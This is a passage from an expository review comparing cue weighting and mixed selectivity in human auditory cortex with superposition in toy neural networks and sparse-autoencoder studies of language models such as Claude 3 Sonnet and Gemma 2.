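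Jurov (2024), in *Modeling Adaptability Mechanisms of Speech Perception*, found a larger mismatch. When the models were given just the two measurements, only the one trained on the *Wall Street Journal* recordings relied more on the first formant. When they were given a fuller description of the sound, the models relied more on duration, whichever collection they were trained on. This last result may be partly an artefact. The network needed inputs of equal size, so Jurov padded the end of each shorter vowel with zeros, and the model could have inferred duration from where the zeros began.

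The comparison between the models and listeners is also only rough, because the words in the listening experiment fell outside the range of the recorded vowels, especially in duration. The models also had no correction for speaking rate, but adding one would probably make duration a more reliable cue and so increase the difference from listeners.

In these results and Toscano and McMurray's, listeners depart from the statistics in opposite directions. They seem to rely more than reliability justifies on the weaker cue for b and p, but on the stronger cue for *bet* and *bat*. Exaggerating overlapping categories would explain the first pattern but could make the second harder to explain. Attention to the main cue would explain the second but could make the first harder to explain. Part of the disagreement may come from the measurements, since one model used averages from carefully produced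 syllables and the others used thousands of vowels from running speech.

People who speak the same language also weight cues differently, in ways that the statistics they share cannot explain. *Strong primary cue weighting is linked to robust dimension-selective attention* describes these differences as stable and considers two explanations. Some people may hear certain acoustic properties more precisely, which would make those cues more reliable for them, or they may be better at attending to the most informative cue. The link stated in the title favours the second explanation, although years of relying on one cue could also improve a person's attention to it.

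## Recordings of speech responses in human auditory cortex

Brain recordings can help show whether listeners correct cues for the talker or move their category boundaries. They can also show whether neurons respond to a single cue, a single speech sound or a mixture. Most of the relevant recordings come from the superior temporal gyrus (STG), a ridge along the side of the brain. The STG does more complex processing than the primary auditory cortex, where many neurons respond to a narrow band of frequencies.

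### Surface electrodes and probes

Doctors sometimes place a grid of electrodes on the surface of a patient's brain to find where seizures start, and some of these patients agree to listen to speech for research. Each electrode picks up the combined activity of thousands of neurons. Researchers usually measure high-gamma activity, the strength of the signal between about 70 and 150 hertz, which rises when nearby neurons fire more.

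A grid of surface electrodes covers a wide area, but it can't show whether the neurons under one electrode all respond to the same thing. If half of them responded only to pitch and half only to vowels, the electrode would record responses to both. A mixed response at the surface is therefore more like an average over many units in a network than like the response of one polysemantic unit.

Thin probes can pick out individual neurons at different depths, but only at one spot. In *Large-scale single-neuron speech sound encoding across the depth of human cortex*, Leonard, Gwilliams and colleagues (2023) used Neuropixels probes, each with 384 recording channels along 7.66 millimetres. Surgeons inserted the probes into tissue they were about to remove, which usually left 10 to 15 minutes for recording.

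### Selectivity for groups of speech sounds

In *Phonetic Feature Encoding in Human Superior Temporal Gyrus*, Mesgarani and colleagues (2014) played 500 sentences by 400 speakers to six people with electrodes on the surface of the brain. For each electrode and each of 33 English speech sounds, they counted how many of the other 32 sounds produced a reliably different response.

Most electrodes in the STG responded selectively to a group of sounds rather than a single sound. One responded strongly to p, t, k, b, d and g, another to s, sh and z, and another to m, n and ng. The groups depended mainly on how the speaker obstructs the air and less on where in the mouth the obstruction is. Some electrodes also distinguished b, d and g from p, t and k.

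The researchers then measured the cues within each group. Electrodes that responded more to vowels with a high first formant tended to respond less to those with a high second formant, so single sites combined the two. For consonants, they compared how each electrode responded to three acoustic properties in plosives, such as p and d, and in fricatives, such as s and f. Across electrodes, sensitivity to duration in one class had a correlation of 0.87 with sensitivity to duration in the other, and the correlations for the other two properties were 0.70 and 0.79.

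Mesgarani and colleagues concluded that selectivity for a group of sounds comes from combined tuning to several cues. The result for duration is also consistent with a stable variable that later stages use differently in different contexts. But the comparison covers only two classes of consonant, and it doesn't show whether a site's response to vowel duration stays the same when stress or speaking rate changes.

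### How the cortex responds to VOT

Natural b and p differ in many ways besides VOT. In *Transformation of a temporal speech cue to a spatial neural code*, Fox, Leonard and colleagues (2020) therefore synthesised six syllables from "ba" to "pa" that differed only in VOT, from 0 to 50 milliseconds. Seven people with surface electrodes identified the syllables, and their answers changed from b to p between 20 and 30 milliseconds.

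Of 346 electrodes that responded to speech, 49 were sensitive to VOT. Of these, 33 responded more strongly to b and 16 to p, and electrodes from the two groups could be just 4 millimetres apart. A classifier could identify from the responses which consonant a person had heard. Randomly shifting the responses by up to 50 milliseconds did not measurably change its accuracy, but removing the differences in strength reduced accuracy to chance. At the peak of the response, the strength of activity at different places therefore carried the information about VOT, a timing cue.

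These sites also distinguished sounds within a category, but only the category they preferred. Sites that preferred p responded more to a VOT of 50 milliseconds than to one of 30, but did not reliably distinguish 0 from 20. *Categorical speech representation in human superior temporal gyrus*, by Chang and colleagues, had earlier reported that responses in the posterior STG change discontinuously across a continuous series of speech sounds, matching perception. The results of Fox and colleagues suggest that the STG also keeps some detail within categories, which a listener would need to reinterpret a sound later.

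They built a five-unit model to show how neurons could do this. One unit detects gaps. The burst at the consonant's release excites it briefly and then inhibits it for a while. If voicing starts soon after the burst, the unit is still inhibited and barely responds. The later voicing starts, the more strongly it responds. Another unit detects coincidences. The burst alone is too weak to activate this unit but makes it more excitable for a moment, so it responds most strongly when voicing starts immediately after the burst.

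The researchers set the model's connections by hand to separate short VOTs from long ones, so its success at that was expected. But the model also produced the graded responses within the preferred category. It also matched when responses began, which was later for longer VOTs at sites that preferred b but not at sites that preferred p.

Both detectors respond to a relation between two events, so a researcher who played the burst and the voicing separately could miss what they do. It is less clear whether the real sites track VOT or the voicing category. An experimenter could test this by offsetting a change in VOT with a change in F0, as in a listening experiment on cue trading, and checking whether the response follows VOT or the category.

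Spanish and English use VOT differently, so comparing their speakers provides another test. In *Shared and language-specific phonological processing in the human temporal lobe*, Bhaya-Grossman, Leonard and colleagues (2025) recorded from 20 people who spoke only Spanish, English or Mandarin as they listened to their own language and a foreign one. Across electrodes whose responses the researchers could predict well, tuning to phonetic features was very similar in the two languages (correlation 0.86). Spanish speakers had slightly more sites tuned to voiced plosives, but individual sites showed no clear difference in their responses to plosives.

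Responses to larger units did depend on experience. Word boundaries, word frequency and the predictability of each speech sound explained more of the activity when people heard their own language. Language-specific cue weights may therefore arise after the responses to individual cues. However, the study used natural sentences with many cues to each consonant, and Bhaya-Grossman and colleagues note that controlled sounds might better detect such differences.

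### Correction for the talker

Sjerps, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *Speaker-normalized sound representations in the human auditory cortex*, recorded from five Spanish speakers during a version of Ladefoged and Broadbent's experiment. Participants heard a sentence followed by a made-up word between *sufu* and *sofo*, and pressed a button to say which they heard. The first formant is lower in *u* than in *o*. The researchers synthesised the sentence with either a low or a high first formant, so that it seemed to come from one of two talkers. Participants heard *sofo* more often after the voice with the low first formant.

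Responses in auditory cortex also shifted with the talker. Sites that responded more to *sofo* than to *sufu* tended to respond more strongly to the same word after the low voice than after the high one. Only 9 of 406 electrodes over the temporal lobe distinguished the vowels very clearly, so the researchers also analyzed each person's overall pattern of activity. They trained a classifier on responses to the clearest *sufu* and *sofo*, then applied it to responses to the sounds in between. In all five people, the classifier's boundary between the two words moved with the talker in the same direction as the listeners' own boundary.

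The response to the vowel had already changed in auditory cortex, which favours correction over a later change of boundary. The evidence isn't conclusive, because participants were choosing between the words during the recording and feedback from the decision could have influenced the response. Sjerps and colleagues interpret the shift as auditory contrast. Neural adaptation to the formants of the sentence would work much like subtracting the talker's average, without the listener needing to identify the talker.

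### Single neurons

Leonard and colleagues recorded 685 neurons at nine sites in eight people, who heard 110 different sentences. Of these neurons, 420 responded to speech. As with surface electrodes, neurons selective for speech sounds responded to groups of sounds, such as nasals or fricatives. Others responded to pitch, stress or the start of a sentence.

The researchers predicted each neuron's firing from 44 features of the sentences and calculated how much each class of features contributed on its own. Every site had one dominant class, which accounted for 25 to 62 per cent of these separate contributions. The dominant class was pitch at four sites, a group of vowels or consonants at four and sentence onsets at one. The neuroscience news site The Transmitter reports that roughly 25 to 50 per cent of the cells at each site encoded something else.

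The mixture arose mostly because different neurons responded to different features. Some neurons responded to several classes of features, but most depended on only a few features. When the researchers also recorded from the cortical surface, the surface signal correlated with neurons at every depth. A surface electrode can therefore seem to respond to a mixture of features even when few of the neurons below it do.

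Neurons can also look mixed because of how researchers describe them. The typical neuron responded to seven or eight separate peaks in frequency. These patterns often matched a group of related sounds, such as vowels made with the tongue high in the mouth, but they would seem arbitrary to someone looking for one preferred frequency.

Leonard and colleagues trained a neural network to predict neurons' firing and examined how the network's sensitivity to sound changed from moment to moment. Some neurons' tuning changed in strength depending on the preceding sound, while for others the preferred pattern of frequencies changed.

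Neurons also differ in how much preceding speech helps predict their response. Jain, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Deep neural networks reveal context-sensitive speech encoding in single neurons*, used HuBERT and WavLM, two networks that learn from recordings without transcripts. They gave the networks between 20 and 1,000 milliseconds of preceding speech and used the resulting activation vectors to predict the firing of neurons in the STG. For some neurons, predictions improved with up to 500 milliseconds of context. For others, context made no difference or made the predictions worse. Two neurons tuned to the same feature could differ in this way, regardless of their depth or apparent cell type.

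That is good evidence that what a neuron responds to and how much context it uses are separate properties, but weaker evidence of compensation. A neuron could depend on earlier speech because it corrects the current cue, or because it is still responding to a previous sound. In fact, Jain and colleagues could use the neurons that benefited most from context to reconstruct sounds from up to 900 milliseconds earlier.

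Activity across a group of neurons can reveal features that are hard to find in any one of them. *Top-down semantic predictions align phonetic neuronal dynamics in human superior temporal gyrus* (Orepić, Truccolo and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings from 624 neurons in three people, further forward in the STG. Two of the participants heard nouns and judged whether each thing was larger or smaller than a foot. The researchers analysed the 23 most active neurons in each person. Only a few, all in one participant, responded significantly to any feature on their own. But the neurons' joint activity separated vowels by tongue height and consonants by how the speaker obstructs the air. The nearest surface electrodes showed neither effect.

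In natural conversation, responses to the successive sounds of a word peaked at about the same time after the word began, rather than at a fixed delay after each sound. Orepić and colleagues take this as a sign that predictions about the word's meaning organise the responses to its sounds. They had conversation data from only two people, and the peak came at 400 milliseconds in one and 250 in the other.

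### Mixed selectivity

Neuroscientists say that a neuron has mixed selectivity if it responds to a combination of variables. The selectivity is linear if the neuron adds up the effects of the variables, and nonlinear if the effect of one variable depends on another. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) described neurons tuned to mixtures of several aspects of a task in the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and decisions.

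Nonlinear mixing can be useful even when a network has plenty of neurons. Suppose a listener has fully learned an accent in which a low F0 signals p and a high F0 signals b, the reverse of ordinary English. Neuron A is 1 when F0 is high and otherwise 0. Neuron B is 1 when the talker has the accent and otherwise 0. No weighted sum of A and B can pick out p for both kinds of talker, because a high F0 has to count for p in one case and against it in the other. A third neuron, C, that is 1 only when A and B are both 1 solves the problem:

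evidence for p = A + B − 2C

The result is 1 for a high F0 without the accent or a low F0 with it, and 0 otherwise. Neuron C responds to a combination of the two variables, but this isn't superposition, in which a network packs many features into few neurons. This network has three neurons for the two variables and their combination. Linear mixing doesn't require superposition either, as the rotated two-neuron layer in the first section showed.

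Orepić and colleagues found the three main directions of neural activity related to speech sounds and the three related to meaning. They then measured the overlap between the two sets on a scale from 0 (at right angles to each other) to 1 (spanning the same space). In three of the four datasets, the overlap was between 0.53 and 0.60. With 23 neurons, all six directions could be at right angles, so a shortage of recorded neurons can't explain this overlap. Randomly chosen directions would overlap by only about 0.13 on average, which suggests that some neurons or patterns of activity are involved in processing both sound and meaning. In the fourth dataset, the overlap was 0.95, probably because the same few responsive neurons dominated both measurements.

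It is also unclear how common nonlinear mixing is. The review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* describes nonlinear mixing as the important form and linear mixing as marginal in recordings. But *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* found only limited nonlinear mixing in either of the two areas it compared. PsyPost reports that only about 2 per cent of the cells Cai and colleagues recorded encoded both grammar and meaning. Such percentages depend on which variables researchers test and how strong a response they require.

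### Limits of the recordings

To show superposition in the cortex, researchers would need to count the features that a group of neurons represents and compare that count with the number of available dimensions. A few hundred neurons and a few minutes of speech are not enough to determine either number. Neurons that respond to only one of the tested features might respond to others that never occurred in the sentences. The participants had epilepsy or brain tumours, but the similar results across people make illness a less likely explanation for the main patterns.

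Researchers also choose which features to test. In the study by Leonard and colleagues, the correlation between predicted and actual firing averaged only 0.18 with all 44 features. Some of the remaining variation is random, but some could reflect features that nobody listed. In *Self-supervised models of audio effectively explain human cortical responses to speech*, Vaidya, Jain and Huth (2022) used brain scans of six people listening to stories. They found that HuBERT's activation vectors predicted activity in auditory cortex better than hand-labelled speech features did, and that the hand-labelled features explained nothing beyond what HuBERT's ninth layer explained. However, the activation vectors also need interpreting. A later section describes an attempt to relate sparse autoencoder latents to EEG, which measures brain activity from the scalp.

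Causal tests are rare. *Parallel and distributed encoding of speech across human auditory cortex* (Hamilton, Oganian and colleagues, 2021) found that electrical stimulation of the STG impaired speech perception, while stimulation of the primary auditory cortex did not. This suggests that the STG contributes to perception, but not that listeners rely on the tuning of particular sites. To show that, an experimenter would need to disrupt, for example, the sites that prefer p and find that listeners then use VOT differently but still distinguish s from f. Stimulating those sites without affecting their neighbours would be difficult, because sites that prefer b can be only 4 millimetres away.

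## Theory and small trained networks: how superposition works

Researchers can't yet count the features that the cortex or a large language model represents, but they know the number in a small artificial network because they choose the features themselves.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks of this kind to find out whether superposition happens. Others had already proposed it to explain polysemantic neurons, but Elhage and colleagues knew of no clear demonstration. Much of the later theory starts from their model.

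### The toy model

The input is a list of feature values, x. Each value is zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to pass the list through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are features, then rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here h is the activation vector, and each column of the matrix W is the direction of one feature. The first equation sums these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. Multiplying h by Wᵀ then gives a reading for every feature, as in the two-neuron layer of the first section. The network adds a learned constant, the bias b, to each reading and applies a ReLU.

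Training adjusts W and b to minimise the sum of *I*(x − x′)² over all features, where *I*, a feature's importance, sets how heavily its errors count.

In one experiment, the network had 20 features and five dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. A version without the ReLU always kept only the five most important features. The version with the ReLU did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, this version stored more than five by using overlapping directions. The less important features overlapped before the most important ones did.

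### Why sparse features can share dimensions

In the smallest case, described in the first section, a single number stores one feature as +1 and another as −1. Shi and colleagues calculate when this is worthwhile. Suppose each feature is independently 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0. If the layer uses its one dimension for the first feature and always outputs 0 for the second, the average squared error is *p*. If it stores both and reads them with ReLUs, it fails only when both are active, because +1 and −1 cancel and the network outputs 0 for both. This gives an average squared error of 2*p*².

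If each feature is active 1 per cent of the time, the error is 0.01 with a reserved dimension and 0.0002 with a shared one. Sharing is better whenever *p* is below one half. This advantage depends on the ReLU as well as on sparsity, because without the ReLU, the first feature would produce a reading of −1 for the second whenever the first was active alone.

The same reasoning applies to larger networks. With 20 independent features that are each active 1 per cent of the time, about 91 per cent of the inputs that contain any feature contain exactly one. Training therefore mostly reduces errors on those inputs, where the ReLU removes negative interference without changing the true readings. A slightly negative bias can also remove small positive interference, but it also reduces the true readings.

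Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension, varying the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 times that of the first. Depending on importance and sparsity, the network left out the second feature, gave it the whole dimension or stored both features in opposite directions. The changes between these outcomes were abrupt, and calculations for the same case also predicted a sudden switch.

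Shi and colleagues report that Scherlis and colleagues later solved a simpler model exactly. The model gives the most important features their own dimensions and drops the least important, while some in between can share dimensions. Sharing helps only if E[x⁴]/E[x²]² is above 3, its value for a normal distribution, where E means the average. If a feature is 0 except with probability *p*, when it is equally likely to be +1 or −1, this ratio is 1/*p*, so sharing helps only if the feature is active less than a third of the time.

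### Three features in two dimensions

Some trained toy networks place three features in a plane at 120 degrees to one another. Their directions could be (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), where 0.87 approximates √3/2. The table shows what happens when different features have a value of 1 and the bias is zero.

| Active features | Activation vector | Readings for features one, two and three | After ReLU |
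|---|---|---|---|
| One | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Two | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Three | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| One and two | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If only one feature is active, the ReLU removes all the interference and the network rebuilds the input exactly. If features one and two are both active, each reduces the other's reading from 1 to 0.5.

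Suppose a researcher looks only at the first neuron and knows that a single feature is active at full strength. A value of −0.5 could mean feature two or feature three. The second neuron resolves the ambiguity, because it is 0.87 for feature two and −0.87 for feature three. Both values are in the same activation vector, whereas a listener may need the rest of the sentence to interpret a vowel's duration.

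When two features are active, the network's readings are wrong, but the vector may still determine the correct values. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, explain this by using the three directions for red, green and blue. If a colour mixes at most two of them, its position in the plane determines how much of each it contains. If it mixes all three, different colours can share a position. For example, a dark red with one third of full red has the same vector as a salmon pink with full red and two thirds each of green and blue, so a decoder given only the vector could not tell them apart.

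Ivanitskiy and colleagues ask only whether the network identifies which features are active, not whether it recovers their strengths. By this standard, readings of 0.5 for both features one and two are correct. But they also assume that every feature is either fully on or off. If feature one were 1 and feature two were 0.2, the reading for feature two would be 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and the ReLU would set it to zero.

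Elhage and colleagues also measured what fraction of a dimension each feature takes up. They scaled the feature's vector to length 1, took its dot product with every feature's unscaled vector, including the feature's own, and added up the squares. The fraction is the squared length of the feature's unscaled vector divided by this sum. In the triangle this gives 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds. Two features in opposite directions get half a dimension each. When they trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the fractions clustered around a few values, including two thirds, one half and two fifths (the value for a regular pentagon).

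### How many features a layer can hold

A layer's capacity depends on how many features are active at once and on how the decoder reads them. Ivanitskiy and colleagues studied layers with *d* dimensions and *n* features. If features are active at random, a suitable set of directions lets a ReLU decoder identify the active ones with high probability, as long as their average number is at most on the order of *d*/log *n*. If the decoder has to succeed for every possible combination, the limit falls to the order of √*d*, even when the directions are spread as evenly as possible. For 10,000 dimensions and a million features, the formulas give roughly 700 and 100 active features. The true limits would differ by constant factors, but the gap shows how many more active features a layer can handle if its decoder is allowed to fail on a few combinations.

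The number of dimensions needed depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues report that if a single linear map has to read every combination of features accurately, the number of dimensions must grow almost with the square of the number of active features. A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of the activation vector can succeed when the number of dimensions grows only in proportion to the number of active features, apart from a logarithmic factor. A network's next layer doesn't perform this search, so a researcher might recover features that the network itself can't easily use.

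In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) calculated how much superposition can reduce reconstruction error. They replaced the ReLU with odd powers, such as cubing, which are easier to analyse. Cubing also suppresses weak interference, since it shrinks a false signal of 0.1 to 0.001 but leaves a true signal of 1 unchanged.

Each network's error is compared with that of a network that always outputs zero. If the feature directions do not overlap, the error is lower by at most the order of *pd*, where *p* is the probability that a feature is active and *d* is the number of dimensions in the layer. With overlapping directions and cubing, the reduction can be of the order of *pd*³, provided that there are more than *d*³ features and *p* is no greater than about 1/*d*³. In a layer with 10 dimensions, the reduction could therefore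 be about 100 times as large with overlap as without it, ignoring constant factors, if each feature is active less than once in 1,000 inputs. For features that are active more often, the upper and lower bounds no longer agree, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### When features occur together

These calculations treat features as independent, but real features often occur together. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained small networks in which some features were always active together. When there was room, the networks gave these features perpendicular directions. With less room they placed them side by side, and with less still they merged them into one direction that represented their sum. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

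Placing correlated features side by side makes sense because the interference between them can be correct. If a text mentions December, for example, a small signal for Christmas caused by interference will often be right. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied this with real text in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They treated 10,000 common words from Wikipedia articles as features and represented each passage as a list, with a 1 for each word that appeared and a 0 for each that didn't. A network like the toy model then had to compress and rebuild these lists.

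The network could hardly reconstruct the word *Beatles* when no other word was present, but in real passages it explained more than half of the variation in whether the word occurred. In 81 per cent of the test passages that contained *Beatles*, the other words improved its reconstruction. When similar words appeared without *Beatles*, the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false signal. The same interference can therefore help in some passages but need filtering in others. It also makes the network less reliable on texts that combine words in unusual ways.

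Correlation can even make the ReLU unnecessary. In one of these networks, the directions for the 12 months overlapped, but a linear decoder still explained 98 per cent of the variation in the month features. This is possible when the correlated features vary mostly along a few shared dimensions. In a network with 800 dimensions, linear decoders could recover the 522 most frequent words to the researchers' standard, while another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder.

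The size of the layer and the training method determine how much a network relies on correlation. With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clear clusters. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions but returned with weight decay, a training penalty on large weights. Prieto and colleagues explain that filtering interference requires a direction of length about 1 for every feature, so the total squared length is close to the number of features. Relying on shared variation can reduce this total to the number of dimensions.

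### What the arrangement of features can reveal

In the same networks, the months formed a circle in calendar order, because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages. Researchers have found similar circles in large language models. But a circle or a map can also arise for reasons unrelated to superposition.

Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the compass direction of one American city from another, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. They used 1,000 cities, and each pair appeared only once, so the pairings contained no correlations for the network to use. The network still arranged the cities like a map, and a linear probe could read the coordinates of cities it had not been trained on. When the researchers kept only the directions in the network's representations that carried the coordinates, its accuracy fell from 98 to 93 per cent. Removing those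 directions instead reduced it to 22 per cent.

This network has a direction for each city in some sense, but it mostly uses two features, one for each coordinate. A neuron that tracked latitude would respond strongly to both Seattle and Minneapolis, so it might look polysemantic to someone who expected one feature per city.

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between two reasons why features share dimensions. Marine biology and abstract algebra might share a dimension because texts rarely discuss both, while the days of the week might share a few dimensions because their order matters. A method that splits the activation vector into separate features can lose information about how the days relate to each other.

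Ivanov and colleagues illustrate their approach with five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, while heads and tails point in opposite directions along a perpendicular axis. The matrix WWᵀ multiplies any vector in the plane by 1.5 and any vector along the axis by 2. Reordering the features doesn't change this matrix, so a researcher can use it to find the two groups without knowing which features belong together. They also proved that when the toy model's features use all of its capacity, the features must divide into evenly spread groups like these.

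However, finding a group does not reveal why it formed. Three independent features can form the same triangle as features for rock, paper and scissors, simply because they share only two dimensions. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would need to check which features occur together and whether later layers use the relations between them.

### Other causes of polysemantic neurons

A neuron can respond to unrelated features even when the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) describes how this can happen by chance. A network's weights are random before training, so some neuron happens to respond slightly more than the others to a given feature. If training also favours sparse activity, that neuron gradually takes over the feature. Sometimes the same neuron starts with the strongest response to two features and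 ends up representing both.

In the toy model that Lecomte and colleagues used, any two features have a 1/*m* chance of starting with the same best neuron, where *m* is the number of neurons. About half of these pairs have opposite signs and can share the neuron without interfering, because the ReLU removes negative readings. For 256 features, this predicts about 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256 and about four in a layer of 4,096. Their experiments agreed well with the formula, but each training input contained only one feature. If two features that shared a neuron often occurred together, their opposite signals would cancel, and separating them would reduce the training loss.

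Features can also fail to line up with neurons without any shortage of dimensions, as in the rotated two-neuron layer of the first section. The calculation itself can cause this. A network can multiply two numbers by using the identity

*xy* = [(*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)²] / 4

Some of the network's neurons would then respond to the sum of *x* and *y*, and others to the difference. These neurons would seem to mix *x* and *y*, but the problem has only two dimensions, so the network doesn't need superposition.

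Alternatively, the network might not represent every feature as a direction. One neuron could, in principle, store two single-digit values as one two-digit number, such as 37 for 3 and 7. A later layer would have to separate the digits, which a single linear reading can't do. Elhage and colleagues accept that several layers could read nonlinear codes but expect such codes to be inefficient in general. Shi and colleagues note that some quantities in trained language models vary along curves, so the assumption of one direction per feature doesn't always hold.

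A neuron may also respond to a word's form regardless of its meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested nine language models with 407 ambiguous words, such as *bank*. They measured how much neurons' responses overlapped when the same word was used in two senses, and when two different words had the same sense. In every model, the average overlap was greater for the shared word than for the shared sense.

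Neurons that detect a word's form are not evidence of superposition, but they seem to explain only a small part of polysemanticity, at least in GPT-2, an early language model. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected for these neurons, they reclassified, on average, about 10 per cent of the neurons in each layer that a standard measure had flagged as polysemantic, which they considered a conservative estimate.

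### Storing features and computing with them

The basic toy model only has to store and reconstruct its inputs. A useful network also has to compute new features from old ones, and interference can make those computations harder.

Elhage and colleagues tested this by training networks to output the absolute value of each input, so that both 0.4 and −0.4 become 0.4. The simplest method uses two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so a layer of 40 neurons could handle 20 features. With 100 sparse inputs, trained networks of this size shared neurons among features and represented more features than they had neurons. Each neuron represented one feature when the inputs were always active, but more neurons became polysemantic as the inputs became sparser.

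The researchers traced how some of the shared neurons worked. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2*a* − 0.5*b*) for two features, *a* and *b*. The network multiplies the neuron's value by 0.5 to get the output for *a* and by 2 to get the output for *b*. If *b* is −1 and *a* is zero, the neuron's value is 0.5, so the output for *b* is correctly 1 and *a* gets a false signal of only 0.25. But if *a* is 1 and *b* is zero, the neuron's value is 2, so the output for *a* is correctly 1 and *b* gets a false signal of 4. Another neuron corrects this by strongly reducing the output for *b* whenever *a* is positive. This makes the total for *b* negative, and the final ReLU sets it to zero.

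Theorists have also found that computing features can require far more neurons than storing them. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit about networks that take pairs of on/off features and report whether both features in each pair are on. The number of these answers that a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, *m*, if few of the answers are yes at once. But a network of fixed depth and precision that can be set up to compute any list of these answers can handle only about *m*²/log *m* of them. This limit does not apply to a network specialised for one particular list, which may need fewer neurons.

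A construction by Hänni and colleagues shows how neurons can share this work. Each neuron adds up a random selection of the inputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it responds only if at least two of its inputs are on. The network computes whether a given pair is on by averaging the outputs of all the neurons connected to both inputs. Other inputs cause some false responses, but these are rare if the inputs are sparse. Hänni and colleagues also showed that the answer for every pair can be read from suitable networks with random weights. A successful probe could therefore detect an answer that the network never learned to use.

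It is less clear whether ordinary training finds such solutions. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse inputs. Its errors were smaller than if it had handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the rest, which suggested it computed more functions than it had neurons. But Bhagat and colleagues found that the network's design had mixed other inputs into each target. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared.

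Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained a network without the mixing. When they minimised the squared error, it handled half the inputs and ignored the rest. When they instead minimised the fourth power of the error, which makes large errors much more costly, the inputs shared neurons, with each input using five to seven neurons and each neuron serving 10 to 12 inputs. Squared error had been enough to produce sharing in the storage model, so evidence that a network stores features in superposition does not show that it also computes with them in superposition.

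### What small networks can establish about large ones

Researchers know every feature in the toy models and can see every direction, so these models prove that ordinary training can produce superposition. It is more likely under some conditions, especially when features are sparse and the decoder is nonlinear. The toy models can't show how many features a large model represents or how many of its polysemantic neurons result from superposition.

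A large language model also has a different task. The toy model has to reproduce its inputs, and the researchers set how much each one matters. A language model only needs to keep information that helps it predict text, so it might ignore many properties of its input. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition and the mixture of polysemantic and single-feature neurons to occur in large models too. They were much less sure about the triangles and pentagons, which they suspected were partly peculiar to the toy model.

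Some observations of large models fit the theory. In the absolute-value networks, many neurons responded mainly to one feature and more weakly to others. Researchers had reported something similar in language models, where a neuron's strongest responses often have a clear theme and its weaker ones do not. The similarity is suggestive, but the other causes of polysemanticity could produce the same pattern.

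Liu and colleagues used a toy model to predict that, when superposition is strong, a model's error falls in proportion to 1/*m*, where *m* is the width of its layers. Shi and colleagues report a similar result for openly available language models, whose error was proportional to about 1/*m* raised to the power 0.91. This is good evidence that the theory at least partly describes large models, although other mechanisms might also produce an exponent near 1.

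Sparse autoencoders can produce thousands of candidate features from a large model, but the researcher chooses the dictionary size in advance, so a dictionary of 32,000 latents is not evidence that the model has 32,000 features.

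## Studies of trained language models: units whose meaning depends on context

### What sparse autoencoders were meant to find

Many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would find a language model's feature directions. In 2023, a team at the AI company Anthropic used one to extract latents with clear, single meanings from a small, one-layer language model.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, then applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three SAEs, the largest with about 34 million latents, on activation vectors from halfway through the model. Training minimised

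|x − x̂|² + λΣ*f*|d|

where x is the activation vector, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of it, *f* is the value of a latent and |d| is the length of its direction. The first term penalises errors. The second adds up the activity of all the latents, so the SAE learns to use only a few at a time, and λ sets the balance between the two. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activation vectors.

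One latent was active on both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. Raising a latent's value could change the model's output in a way that matched the latent's label. But Templeton and colleagues warned that their set of latents was incomplete and that they had no rigorous way to check whether it captured the model's own computations.

Later tests have lowered expectations for SAEs. Shi and colleagues describe a comparison by Wu and colleagues of methods for detecting 500 concepts in two sizes of Google's open model Gemma 2. Probes and other methods that learned from labelled examples detected the concepts better than SAE latents did. In another study, probes built on SAE latents did worse on average than ordinary probes, even when labels were scarce or unreliable. SAEs can still suggest concepts that nobody had thought to look for, a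 use that neither comparison tested.

### Latents that depend on other latents

An SAE latent is easiest to use if its meaning stays the same regardless of which other latents are active. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for latents in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B whose meaning depends on the others. They scored each pair of latents by dividing the number of tokens that activated both by the number that activated at least one. They then removed the links between low-scoring pairs, which left clusters of latents that tend to be active together.

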